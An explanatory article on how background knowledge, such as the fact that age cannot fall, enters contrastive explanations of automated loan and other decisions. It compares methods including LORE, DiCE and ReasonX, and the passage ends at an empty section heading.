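# Background Knowledge in Explaining Automated Decisions: Constraints, Ontologies and Natural Laws

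## How automated decisions are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that develops ways to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Many of those outputs are decisions about people, as when a bank's software refuses a loan or a court's software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. An explanation of such a decision normally draws on the model and on data. It can also draw on background knowledge, meaning relevant information that the data do not explicitly contain, such as the fact that nobody grows younger. The standard methods make little use of this knowledge.

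### A refused loan

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a program refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The program is a classifier, a function that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". Each case is called an instance, and the clerk's age, job and income are the features of this one.

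Some classifiers, such as decision trees, are easy to read. A decision tree is a series of branching conditions. An instance starts at the root, follows the branch whose condition it meets, and ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. The table lists the clerk's path through the example tree, followed by the four paths that end in a loan. All other paths end in refusal.

| Age | Job | Income | Decision |
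|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | clerk | 900 or less | refuse |
| 25 or under | clerk | over 900 | grant |
| over 17, up to 25 | other | any | grant |
| over 25 | other | 1,500 or less | grant |
| over 25 | any | over 1,500 | grant |

Most classifiers are black boxes, meaning their workings are either too complex to read or inaccessible to outsiders. Even a model with few inputs can be complex. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a neural network on just three features, and it had 941 adjustable weights.

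One remedy is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box, and interpret that instead. LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, builds a new surrogate for each decision. It starts with copies of the application, then alters and recombines them over ten generations, keeping variants that stay close to the original. It does this once to collect variants that the black box refuses and again to collect variants that it grants. LORE then trains a decision tree on both groups to predict the black box's decisions. Researchers call the resulting explanation local because it describes the black box only for applications similar to this one.

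The reliability of these explanations depends on fidelity, which is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the model it describes. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, Guidotti and colleagues measured an average fidelity of 0.988 out of 1 for the local trees, against 0.571 for a single tree covering everyone. They used the F1 score, which is related to percentage agreement. The 0.988 is somewhat inflated because it was measured on the same artificial neighbours used to train each tree. For the actual person whose decision needed explaining, the local tree agreed with the black box in 92.5 percent of cases, so roughly one explanation in thirteen was for a decision the black box had not made.

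### Four forms of explanation

A decision rule is the most direct explanation to read off a decision tree. It combines the conditions on the path the instance followed. An example is "if the applicant is 25 or under, works as a clerk and has an income of 900 or less, then refuse".

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the model's output. For the clerk, it might give income a large negative number, job a smaller one and age something near zero. LIME, a popular method, obtains these numbers by fitting a linear model to random variations of the instance. SHAP, probably the best known, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) points out that the numbers show which parts of the input mattered to the model, but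 not why.

A contrastive explanation describes what would have to change for the decision to change. The clerk would get the loan with an income over 900, or with another kind of job. LORE finds these answers by searching the paths that end in a loan for those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails to meet. Both answers here need one change, while the other two paths need two. A contrastive example is a single altered instance that receives the other decision, such as the same clerk with an income of 901. Many papers use "counterfactual" for all of this. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) avoids the word because it already has a related but different meaning in the statistics of causality. Researchers speak of recourse when the explanation is meant to show a person how to get a better decision.

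A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. For the clerk, it consists of job and income. The decision rule refuses every clerk with an income of 800, so this clerk, who is 22, would also be refused at 60. Age is therefore not part of the sufficient reason, although the rule mentions it.

### Searching for the nearest other decision

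Contrastive examples have attracted the most work on background knowledge, and most of that work builds on one formula. Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one, without any need to lay open the model. The formula, usually called an objective because a computer searches for the instance that makes it smallest, is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

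$x$ is the original instance, $x'$ is the altered one, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the altered instance, and $y'$ is the desired score. The prediction term is the squared difference between the two scores, which is zero when the altered instance gets the desired score. The distance term $d(x,x')$ measures how much has changed. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction term counts relative to the distance term. In practice, the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Each increase puts more weight on reaching the target, so the search accepts a larger distance where necessary. If the search does not get stuck in a local minimum, the result is the nearest instance that gets the desired decision.

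"Nearest" needs a definition, since a year of age and a unit of money have no common scale. The one that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The distance measure divides the size of the change in each feature $k$ by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values and the middle value. Changes therefore count for less in features that vary a lot. Adding up the differences without squaring them also tends to produce examples in which only a few features change.

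In the researchers' own trials, the formula sometimes produced absurd values. They applied it to records of American law students, in which race was coded as 0 or 1. With a cruder distance measure than the one they recommend, the search returned a race of 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The recommended measure brought the grades back to normal, but race still took fractional values until the researchers fixed it by hand, which amounts to adding background knowledge.

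Even the repaired output contained advice that no one could follow. According to it, two Black students would get an average predicted score if they had different exam results and were white. This advice is still valuable as a description of the model, and Wachter and colleagues treat it as evidence that the prediction depended on race. A filter that deleted every impossible change would also have deleted that evidence.

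### The 45-year-old applicant

Laura State's *Logic Programming for XAI* (2021) gives an example in which the problem is harder to spot because every number is ordinary. An unemployed applicant aged 45 asks for 10,000 and is refused. The decision rule behind the refusal covers people over 40 who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. The contrastive rule covers people aged 40 or under who have no job and ask for 5,000 or less. To follow it as advice, the applicant would have to borrow at most half as much and become at least five years younger, which is impossible.

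State adapted the case from Guidotti and colleagues, so the advice is a rule read from a tree, not a solution of the objective above. However, the objective would also have allowed it. The nearest instance that fits the rule is an applicant aged 40 with no job and a loan amount of 5,000. The model grants that loan, so the prediction term adds no penalty. If the median absolute deviation is 10 years for age and 2,500 for the amount, the distance term is 5/10 + 5,000/2,500 = 2.5.

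The formula does not mark the age change as impossible. It uses the size of a difference and ignores its direction, so becoming five years younger counts the same as becoming five years older. With these figures, the age change makes up only a fifth of the total. The formula also leaves out what the loan is for, which determines whether 5,000 is any use. The smaller loan would not help an applicant who needs 10,000 to replace a roof.

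LORE has the same gap when it chooses among paths. It counts unmet conditions, giving a condition on age the same weight as any other. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can lower their age and that the measure could take such knowledge into account. *FCx*, a 2026 paper on generating feasible examples, still uses this problem to motivate its method, with the example of a job applicant who would have to become younger.

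A check against the data would catch a grade average of 8.4, but not an impossible change of age from 45 to 40, because a table with one row per person does not record changes. A jobless 40-year-old who asks for 5,000 is an unremarkable applicant, and the bank may have dozens like that on file. In *counterfactuals*, a description of a software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) distinguish plausibility from actionability among the properties they want from a contrastive example. A plausible example resembles real data, while an actionable one leaves unchangeable features alone and keeps changes within a workable range. The objective of Wachter and colleagues rewards neither property. It favours examples that receive the other decision, stay close to the original case and, through the choice of distance, change few features.

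### What the explainer takes for granted

The general cause is that an explainer working from data alone treats combinations of feature values as possible unless someone rules them out. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes "naive assumptions" that the variables are independent, and defend this on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can check their records for errors without one. LORE relies on a similar assumption when it builds artificial neighbours, because it replaces values at random, feature by feature. Attribution methods are also affected. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that methods which vary the inputs, including Shapley values, query the model about unrealistic cases whenever features depend on each other. The model was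 trained on few or no such cases, so its outputs for them are a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with DiCE, a widely used generator of contrastive examples. They collected rules that hold throughout a dataset and counted the generated examples that broke at least one. Across four standard datasets, the share ranged from 55.9 to 100 percent. In their example, DiCE raises the predicted price of a one-bedroom Manhattan apartment by giving it six bedrooms, where the sample data suggest a limit of four. Six-bedroom apartments do exist in Manhattan, so an example that breaks such a rule conflicts with the data but is not always impossible, though the rates are high even after generously allowing for this.

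Even a realistic example can mislead people about what to do. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note that such advice assumes, among other things, that a change in feature values corresponds to some action in the world. Dandl and colleagues explain that advice to earn more holds only if all other features stay the same, but people usually earn more because they have changed position or gained experience, and by then they are older.

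By default, the person reading the explanation has to supply this missing context. Beckh and colleagues describe the task as "delegated to the user", who may well lack the knowledge for it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant who learns that she would get a loan if she had 14,000 dollars in her account instead of 4,000. She expects that with a raise she can save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and has a higher income. It may hold if the bank uses a simple model, but it may not if the model is complex, and she cannot tell which kind the bank uses. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that the bank determine the range of circumstances in which the advice holds and state it alongside the advice.

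## What counts as background knowledge

State and colleagues define background knowledge broadly, as the relevant information that the data do not explicitly contain. It includes simple facts, such as that nobody can change their place of birth, and natural laws. It also includes the requirements of the person who receives the explanation, such as the smallest loan that would still pay for a new roof.

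A toy model from the same paper illustrates the role of a natural law. The model has two inputs, the temperature of a room and the number of degrees that a heater adds to it. It classifies a cup of water in the room as liquid if the sum is between 0 and 100 °C. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the heater is off, so the water is classified as liquid. A search for the smallest change that would alter this classification returns a heater that adds −20 degrees. But heaters turn energy into heat and cannot cool a room. When the search is limited to changes that are physically possible, it returns a heater that adds 80 degrees.

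Facts and laws hold for everyone, while a requirement holds for one person, who can change her mind about it. For this reason, State separates real-world constraints from user-based ones and says their use depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer looking for errors or bias in a model needs few or no constraints. Advice to an applicant must respect the real-world constraints and any user-based ones that apply to that applicant. Some constraints are hard to classify. For example, if a loan term can change only in steps of three months, the applicant has to treat that as a fact, although the bank could change it.

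### Rules mined from the data

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use rules that a program extracts from the training data as background knowledge, provided that the data are trustworthy. Such rules would seem not to qualify if background knowledge is what the data do not show. The paper illustrates the idea with six records of people's education, work and family status. One rule that fits all six records is that every husband is married, which is true by definition. Another, used in a later example, is that every man who lives outside a family is separated. This second rule rests on a single record and is refuted by any bachelor who lives alone, but a reader could not tell from the six records alone which rule to trust.

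Definitions disagree on whether rules mined from the training data count as background knowledge. State and colleagues' definition could include them because it uses the word "explicitly", and no single record contains a rule. But *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods that train models on knowledge as well as data, requires the knowledge to come from "an independent source", which excludes anything mined from the training data.

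A practical argument supports the stricter view. Explainers need background knowledge to judge cases that are not in the data, but a mined rule means only that the sample contains no exception. An explainer that uses the rule as a constraint treats unseen exceptions as impossible. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on held-back records and found an average accuracy above 99 percent. However, they extracted an average of about 2,100 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 percent of people, the average new person breaks 20 of them. The failures probably cluster, so that most people break no rules and a few unusual people break many. The explainer would then treat those unusual people as impossible.

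Even a simple range can go wrong in this way. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which presents a method for training models so that their contrastive examples become more realistic, gives the human lifespan as a natural limit on age. For tables of data, though, its method infers the limits from the sample. The lower limit is the smallest observed value or the mean minus three standard deviations, whichever is lower. The upper limit is the largest observed value or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is higher. If a bank's applicants have a mean age of 35 with a standard deviation of 13, and the oldest is 70, the limits are −4 and 74. The method would then allow an age of −4 but rule out 75.

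It seems best to treat a mined rule as a candidate for background knowledge until something outside the sample supports it, such as the meaning of a word, a statute or a specialist's judgement. Dasgupta (2025) does roughly this in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, where a program discovers possible dependencies between features and a user then approves them.

Whether a fact counts as background knowledge also depends on the dataset. The fact that nobody grows younger would not count for a bank that records the same customers every year, because the bank could learn it from the data.

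### Sources, forms and points of entry

Von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. The context matters even for natural laws. The toy model's upper limit of 100 degrees is right at sea level, but at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90. A person's own requirements fit this definition poorly, because they describe what she needs and can hardly be validated except by asking her. The poor fit is understandable, since their survey is about training better models, not advising people.

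The survey classifies knowledge by its source, its form and where it enters the training of a model. It lists three sources. Scientific knowledge comes from fields such as physics and engineering, which usually validate it by experiment. World knowledge consists of everyday facts that almost everyone knows. An earlier version of the survey gives the example that a bird has feathers and can fly. Such facts are not always reliable, since penguins cannot fly. Expert knowledge belongs to a group of specialists, who may hold part of it as intuition.

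The taxonomy lists eight forms:

- algebraic equations, including inequalities
- differential equations
- simulation results
- spatial invariances, such as the fact that a rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat
- logic rules
- knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts with links for the relations between them
- probabilistic relations
- human feedback

The form of background knowledge tends to depend on its source. Scientific knowledge mostly comes as equations or simulations, and world knowledge as rules, graphs or invariances. Expert knowledge mostly comes as probabilities or feedback, which allow for uncertainty.

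Developers can bring this knowledge into training at four points. They can add it to the training data, for instance as simulated cases. They can build it into the hypothesis set, the range of models that training chooses from, by giving a neural network a particular structure. They can put it into the learning algorithm, often as a penalty on models that violate it. Or they can use it to check the final hypothesis, which is the trained model.

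The fact that nobody grows younger has no obvious place among these four. It is world knowledge and easy to write as an inequality, but it concerns the difference between two instances. A model that decides on one application at a time never compares two ages, so the comparison arises only when someone asks how the applicant could get a different decision.

### Into the model, into the explainer and back

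Beckh and colleagues fill this gap by adding the explainer as a place where knowledge can enter. They describe three routes. Knowledge can go into the model, which makes the model easier to understand. It can go into the explainer, for example as a ban on contrastive examples that lower someone's age. It can also come from explanations, when people see how a model reaches its outputs, notice a fault and use that knowledge to correct the model.

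In one medical example from the survey, background knowledge goes into the model itself. Choi and colleagues predict a patient's future diseases from past diagnoses and an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field. Medical ontologies arrange diseases in a tree, with specific diagnoses under broader categories. The program turns each concept in the tree into a list of numbers, then represents a diagnosis as a weighted mixture of the lists for relevant concepts, learning the weights from data. For a patient with viral pneumonia, the weights might be 0.3 for that diagnosis, 0.5 for pneumonia in general and 0.2 for lung disease. A doctor can read these weights as a partial explanation because each belongs to a concept with a familiar name. The weights show what went into the representation, but not how the rest of the model uses it.

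The best-known cases of the route back into the model involve shortcuts. In one set of photographs, most of the pictures of horses carried a photographer's watermark, and a classifier learned to look for the watermark instead of the horse. Rieger and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in images for skin-cancer screening. Coloured patches lay next to some of the lesions, but only in one of the classes, so a network could use the patches to guess the class. An explanation that highlights the important parts of an image can expose such a shortcut. An expert then marks the patches as irrelevant, and the developers retrain the network with an extra penalty. In a simplified form of the version that Ross and colleagues popularised, training minimises

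$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_i\left(a_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the expert has marked pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The penalty therefore grows with the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Rieger and colleagues replaced the derivative with a different measure of importance, and their network did significantly better than one trained with the method of Ross and colleagues.

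Both examples produce a different model. A refused applicant usually wants to know about the model that refused her, so in her case the knowledge has to go into the explainer. But nobody gave the model that knowledge, so an explanation that relies on it risks describing the world better than it describes the model.

### Older accounts of explanation

Philosophers discussed what knowledge of the world contributes to an explanation long before machine learning. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular conditions. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water, and the laws concern heat conduction and thermal expansion. The glass warms first and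 expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass.

A refused loan fits this pattern in an odd way, because the general statements it follows from are the model's own formulas, not laws of the domain, and the particular conditions are the applicant's data. Even for a small neural network, the complete derivation would involve hundreds of weights and be useless to most people. Economics may explain why older applicants tend to earn more, but only the model's structure can explain why its score rises with income. If a model has learned something false, citing the true law gives a false account of its decision. Domain laws are still useful because they determine which other applicants could exist and what else would change if an applicant earned more.

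In *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), Peter Gärdenfors argued that what explains an event to someone depends on what that person already believes. In his example, a man who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing has lung cancer. Someone who knows about his job but not about the danger of asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows the danger needs to hear about his job. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this idea in the second part of *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Roughly, they define an explanation as a fact that the recipient is not certain of, but that would be a cause of the event in every situation she considers possible where the fact is true.

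This approach suits automated decisions better, since a model's output has causes even though no law of nature links a low income to a refusal. It also implies that two people may need different explanations of the same decision. A loan officer who knows that clerks need an income over 900 may only need to see the income on file, which could have been mistyped, while the applicant knows her income and needs the threshold. The explainer uses background knowledge here to decide what to leave out, rather than to rule out impossible cases.

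Builders of expert systems, which reason with rules obtained from specialists, met the problem in practice. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, recount that the first generation explained a conclusion by listing the inference rules that led to it. The second generation also described the system's problem-solving strategy. Researchers then sought "deep" explanations, which need a separate model of the domain and some idea of what the user knows.

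William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) illustrates why a separate domain model helps. Swartout worked on a program that advises doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. An ordinary program of this kind can report that it lowered the dose because the patient's calcium was high, but it cannot justify the step because its code does not contain the programmer's reason. Swartout wrote down facts about the domain, such as that high calcium and digitalis can both provoke dangerous heart rhythms. Separately, he wrote down principles for solving problems, such as lowering the dose when a patient's condition adds to a danger of the drug. XPLAIN combined the two to write the advisory program and recorded each step, and it could use this record to justify the lower dose.

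These justifications are faithful because the advice came from the recorded facts and principles. A trained classifier does not derive its recommendations this way. An explainer could attach the same fact about calcium to a classifier's recommendation, and it would be a good medical reason for the lower dose, but only an examination of the classifier can show whether the fact had anything to do with the output.

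### Obtaining the knowledge

Swartout had to write his facts and principles down by hand. Today there are easier ways to obtain background knowledge, each with its own typical error.

| Way of obtaining it | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | specialists' time | leaving out what seems obvious to them |
| Using existing databases | matching their concepts to the data | categories made for another purpose |
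| Mining the data | a little computing time | taking a gap in the sample for an impossibility |
| Asking language models | a little computing time, plus checks | plausible relations that do not exist |

Expert knowledge takes a lot of work to collect because it has to be detailed. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), specialists who help a program work out which variables cause which must identify the relevant variables, state which directions of influence are allowed and name the relations that cannot exist. Using an existing database avoids most of this work, but not every field has one. Medicine has large ontologies such as ICD-10, a classification of diseases that health services use for statistics and billing. But two diagnoses that are close together in such a classification may still call for different decisions.

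Yu and colleagues mined all rules within 30 seconds for 59 of 62 datasets. But *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) points out that the database methods suit structural constraints better than rules that depend on context or domain knowledge. Some explainers therefore accept more than one source of background knowledge. The contrastive example generator in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) can learn the dependencies between features from data or take some or all of them from experts.

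Language models are trained on a great deal of text about most domains, which makes them an attractive substitute for experts. Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz, in *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*, call them "scalable but noisy proxies for domain knowledge". *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model, asked about the causal links in several standard test networks, was better at giving the direction of a link than at judging whether one existed. Its accuracy on existence fell to 52.2 percent for one network and 43.9 percent for another. Good results on well-known networks can also mislead, because the model may have memorised those networks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* therefore tests language models on newly generated networks. Its method keeps only links on which repeated answers agree, and the data can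 still overrule them.

Checking proposed constraints against data helps a great deal. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, give a language model a description of a dataset, summary statistics for each column and 100 sample rows. The model proposes constraints that a computer can execute, such as "delivery time is not before order time". A program tests each constraint on every row to which it applies and accepts it if at most 0.5 percent of those rows break it. Otherwise the program returns up to 20 of the offending rows, and the model has three attempts to revise the constraint.

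Zhao and colleagues tested the method by using the constraints to find invalid rows in a mixture of valid and invalid ones. They measured precision, the share of flagged rows that really are invalid. Checking and revising the constraints helped most with logical dependencies, in which the values of some columns limit the values another can take. For these, constraints from a single prompt had a precision of 0.442, which rose after checks and revisions to 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.963 for Claude Sonnet 5. For equations, a single prompt already gave 0.950 and 0.933, respectively.

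Sending sample rows to an outside company can be a problem when the rows describe bank customers or patients. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Distribution Matching* by giving the language model only the column names and descriptions, then checking its proposals against the training data themselves.

A constraint can agree with the data and still be false, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If no woman in a company's records holds a senior post, a rule that women never hold one could pass the check. An explainer with that rule would never tell a woman that a promotion would get her the loan. Conversely, if clerks have mistyped the date in 1 percent of orders, the check rejects the correct rule that delivery cannot come before the order.

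The systems of Afonja, Wang and Zhao and their colleagues all generate synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones. Comparable work on explanations is hard to find. Some of the method should carry over, since a contrastive example is also an artificial record that ought to be possible. But Zhao and colleagues use only constraints that a program can test on one record at a time. "Age cannot fall" can't be tested this way, because it compares the applicant today with the applicant after the change. A language model can easily propose this constraint, but there is no way to confirm it from a table with one row per person.

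## Adding constraints to contrastive explanations

An explainer can apply the rule that age cannot fall even if it has not confirmed the rule from data. A search for contrastive examples always involves two instances, the original and the altered one, so a developer can write the rule as a condition that links them. The search then returns only examples that meet the condition.

### Writing knowledge as linear constraints

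State and colleagues present ReasonX, a program that accepts background knowledge as linear constraints. A linear constraint multiplies features by fixed numbers, adds up the results and compares the total with another fixed number. "The loan is at most four times the income" is linear, but "weight divided by the square of height is at most 30" is not. In the table, a prime marks the altered instance, so age′ is the applicant's age in the contrastive example.

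| Kind of constraint | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | place of birth | birthplace′ = birthplace |
| It can change in one direction | age | age′ ≥ age |
| It changes only as a consequence | an amount in dollars that depends on the amount in euros | dollars′ = 1.16 × euros′ |
| It stays within bounds | age | 0 ≤ age′ ≤ 120 |

State and colleagues distinguish feasibility constraints, which limit how a feature may change, from consistency constraints, which limit the values it may take. Only the bounds on age in the last row are a consistency constraint. The currency example assumes that a euro buys 1.16 dollars. The paper prints the equation with the currencies swapped, apparently by mistake, and ReasonX would enforce the swapped equation just as strictly.

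Personal requirements and natural laws can take the same form. An applicant who needs 10,000 for a roof adds amount′ ≥ 10,000, and the fact that the heater cannot cool a room becomes heating′ ≥ 0. A constraint can also relate several features. If each step on a scale of education takes at least a year, then age′ ≥ age + (education′ − education) excludes explanations in which a person gains education faster than that.

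ReasonX adds some constraints automatically, based on the type of each feature. For a categorical feature, such as race, it creates one variable per category, restricts each to 0 or 1, and requires them to add up to 1. This would have ruled out the race value of 0.3 that Wachter and colleagues' search returned.

The contrastive rule for the unemployed 45-year-old required an age of 40 or under. No instance can satisfy this rule under the constraint age′ ≥ 45, so ReasonX would discard it and try any other path in the tree that ends in a loan, such as one for applicants with a job.

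### How ReasonX finds an answer

ReasonX works on a decision tree, which can be the model that made the decision or a surrogate for a black box. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, so it translates directly into linear constraints. ReasonX combines these with the user's constraints using seven operators.

| Operator | What it returns |
|---|---|
| inst(x, T, l, p) | the paths on which tree T gives instance x the decision l with a confidence of at least p |
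| {U} | the user's constraints |
| cross(A, B, …) | every combination of one entry from each set |
| sat(A) | the combinations that some set of values can satisfy |
| π<sub>w</sub>(A) | what the constraints in A imply for the features w alone |
| relax(A) | the same constraints, with "less than b" replaced by "at most b − ε" for a tiny ε, and likewise for "more than" |
| inf(A, d) | the combinations in A, each with the added condition that d is as small as possible |

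Every operator returns a set of constraints, so the result of one query can become part of the next. Mathematicians call such a system a closed algebra. To find the nearest contrastive examples for an instance $x$ with decision 0, ReasonX evaluates

$$\pi_{x'}\Bigl(\mathrm{inf}\bigl(\mathrm{relax}(\mathrm{sat}(\mathrm{cross}(\mathrm{inst}(x,T,0,p),\ \mathrm{inst}(x',T,1,p),\ \{U\}))),\ d(x,x')\bigr)\Bigr)$$

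One example in the paper uses a decision tree with two features and a single split. The tree gives decision 0 if $x_1+x_2<5$ and decision 1 otherwise. The original instance is (2, 2), and the user requires that $x_1$ stay the same.

1. The inst operator supplies $x_1+x_2<5$ for the original instance and $x'_1+x'_2\ge 5$ for the altered one.
2. The cross operator joins these to the user's constraints, $x_1=2$, $x_2=2$ and $x'_1=x_1$.
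3. The sat operator keeps the combination, because some values satisfy all of it. If the user had also capped $x'_2$ at 2.5, nothing would remain and ReasonX would return "No answer".
4. Projecting the constraints onto the altered instance gives $x'_1=2$ and $x'_2\ge 3$. This is the contrastive rule.
5. Minimising the distance $|x'_1-x_1|+|x'_2-x_2|$ gives the nearest contrastive example, (2, 3), at a distance of 1.

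ReasonX does not need a prediction term like the one in Wachter and colleagues' objective, because the constraints from the tree already guarantee the decision. It minimises only the distance, and does this separately for each combination of paths, so a user may receive several examples, each the nearest for its combination.

The user's constraints only select among the tree's own paths, so every example ReasonX returns correctly shows what the tree would decide, even if the background knowledge is wrong. Wrong knowledge can still remove examples that the person could have used.

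The relax operator matters mainly when the user leaves some features open. Suppose only $x_1=2$ is known. The original instance can then have any $x_2$ below 3, and the altered one any value from 3 upwards. The gap between them can be arbitrarily small but never zero, so there is no smallest distance. Replacing "below 3" with "at most 3 − ε" makes 3 − ε and 3 the nearest pair.

Leaving features open lets a user ask about a whole group. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023), in *Reason to explain*, illustrate this with a fictional applicant who is refused a loan of at least 10,000 euros. According to ReasonX, the applicant would get the loan by paying off a car lease or by being 45 instead of 35. The applicant finds the age condition odd and asks about anyone aged 35 or under with an otherwise identical profile. ReasonX finds that the model refuses all of them, which suggests that the model may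 be biased against younger applicants.

### Advice that two models accept

ReasonX can also search for examples that work under more than one model. Suppose a second tree has the same form as the one above but splits at 6. With $x_1$ still fixed at 2, the altered instance needs $x'_2\ge 4$ to get decision 1 from both trees. Values from 3 up to but not including 4 get decision 1 only from the original tree.

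This can happen when a bank retrains its model. State and colleagues simulated it with Adult Income, a dataset of 1994 US census records, using predictions of whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars as a stand-in for credit decisions. They split the records in half and trained a tree on each half. For a 61-year-old man with a low predicted income, the nearest example under the first tree had a capital gain just above 5,095.50 dollars. Under the second, it was just above 5,119. If he had followed the first tree's advice to the dollar, he would have missed the new threshold by about 23 dollars.

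He could also have gained too much. Under the earlier tree, one contrastive rule covers gains from 5,095.50 to 5,316.50 and the other covers gains above 7,055.50, so neither covers a gain of 6,000. A reader can see this gap from the rules but not from a single contrastive example.

ReasonX can find advice that satisfies both trees, but only once both exist, and an applicant usually needs the advice before the bank retrains.

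### Comparison with DiCE

DiCE, the generator that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), extends the objective of Wachter and colleagues to a set of $k$ examples, $c_1$ to $c_k$:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{loss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

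The first two terms again reward the desired decision and closeness to the original. The determinant of $K$ rewards variety. For two examples, it equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so it is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Variety partly makes up for missing background knowledge. If the program lacks the information that an applicant cannot work longer hours, it helps to suggest a different change as well.

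DiCE lets the user set a range for each feature, such as an income of at most 200,000, or list the features that may change. Some conditions link features, such as the condition that a higher degree takes time to earn. The original version of DiCE handles these after the search, by deleting the examples that break them. When Mothilal and colleagues tried this, more than a third of the examples that changed someone's education were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without growing older. Deleting these examples keeps them from the user, but it can leave the user with nothing even when a feasible example exists. ReasonX can apply the condition about degrees during the search.

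State and colleagues compared DiCE and ReasonX on 100 test instances from Adult Income. The black box was XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. DiCE queried it directly, while ReasonX used a surrogate tree. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.921 at a depth of three splits and 0.948 at a depth of five.

State and colleagues measured distance with the L1 norm, which adds up the changes in all features. They divided each numerical change by the feature's range and counted a change of category as 1. For each person, they took the nearest example that a program found, then averaged the distances over everyone. DiCE's figures depend on how many examples they requested, which varied from two to five.

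| Features held fixed | ReasonX, depth 3 | ReasonX, depth 5 | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.821 to 1.036 |
| weekly working hours | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.832 to 0.998 |
| race and sex | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.532 to 0.727 |

ReasonX found much nearer examples than DiCE, but it gave an answer for only 96 percent of the instances, while DiCE did so for 100 percent. The test also favours ReasonX somewhat, because it measures both programs by the distance that ReasonX minimises, whereas DiCE normally uses one based on the median absolute deviation. However, State and colleagues set DiCE's weight for variety to zero, so the gap is not caused by DiCE trying to offer different options.

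Adding constraints can never bring the nearest possible example closer. When race and sex were held fixed, ReasonX's average distance at depth 3 rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.067, but DiCE's average distances fell by about a third. DiCE's unconstrained search must therefore have missed nearer examples, probably because it often changed race or sex, and each such change adds 1 to the distance.

Fixing race and sex only slightly reduced the average number of contrastive rules ReasonX produced per person at depth 3, from 4.34 to 3.86. A ReasonX query took about 0.05 seconds, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for DiCE.

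A change can be small in distance but hard to make, as State and colleagues acknowledge. Capital gains in this dataset run from 0 to about 100,000 dollars, so an extra 6,500 dollars is a distance of only 0.065. Most people in the data have no capital gains, and someone without investments could hardly produce a gain of 6,500 dollars.

### When the surrogate is wrong

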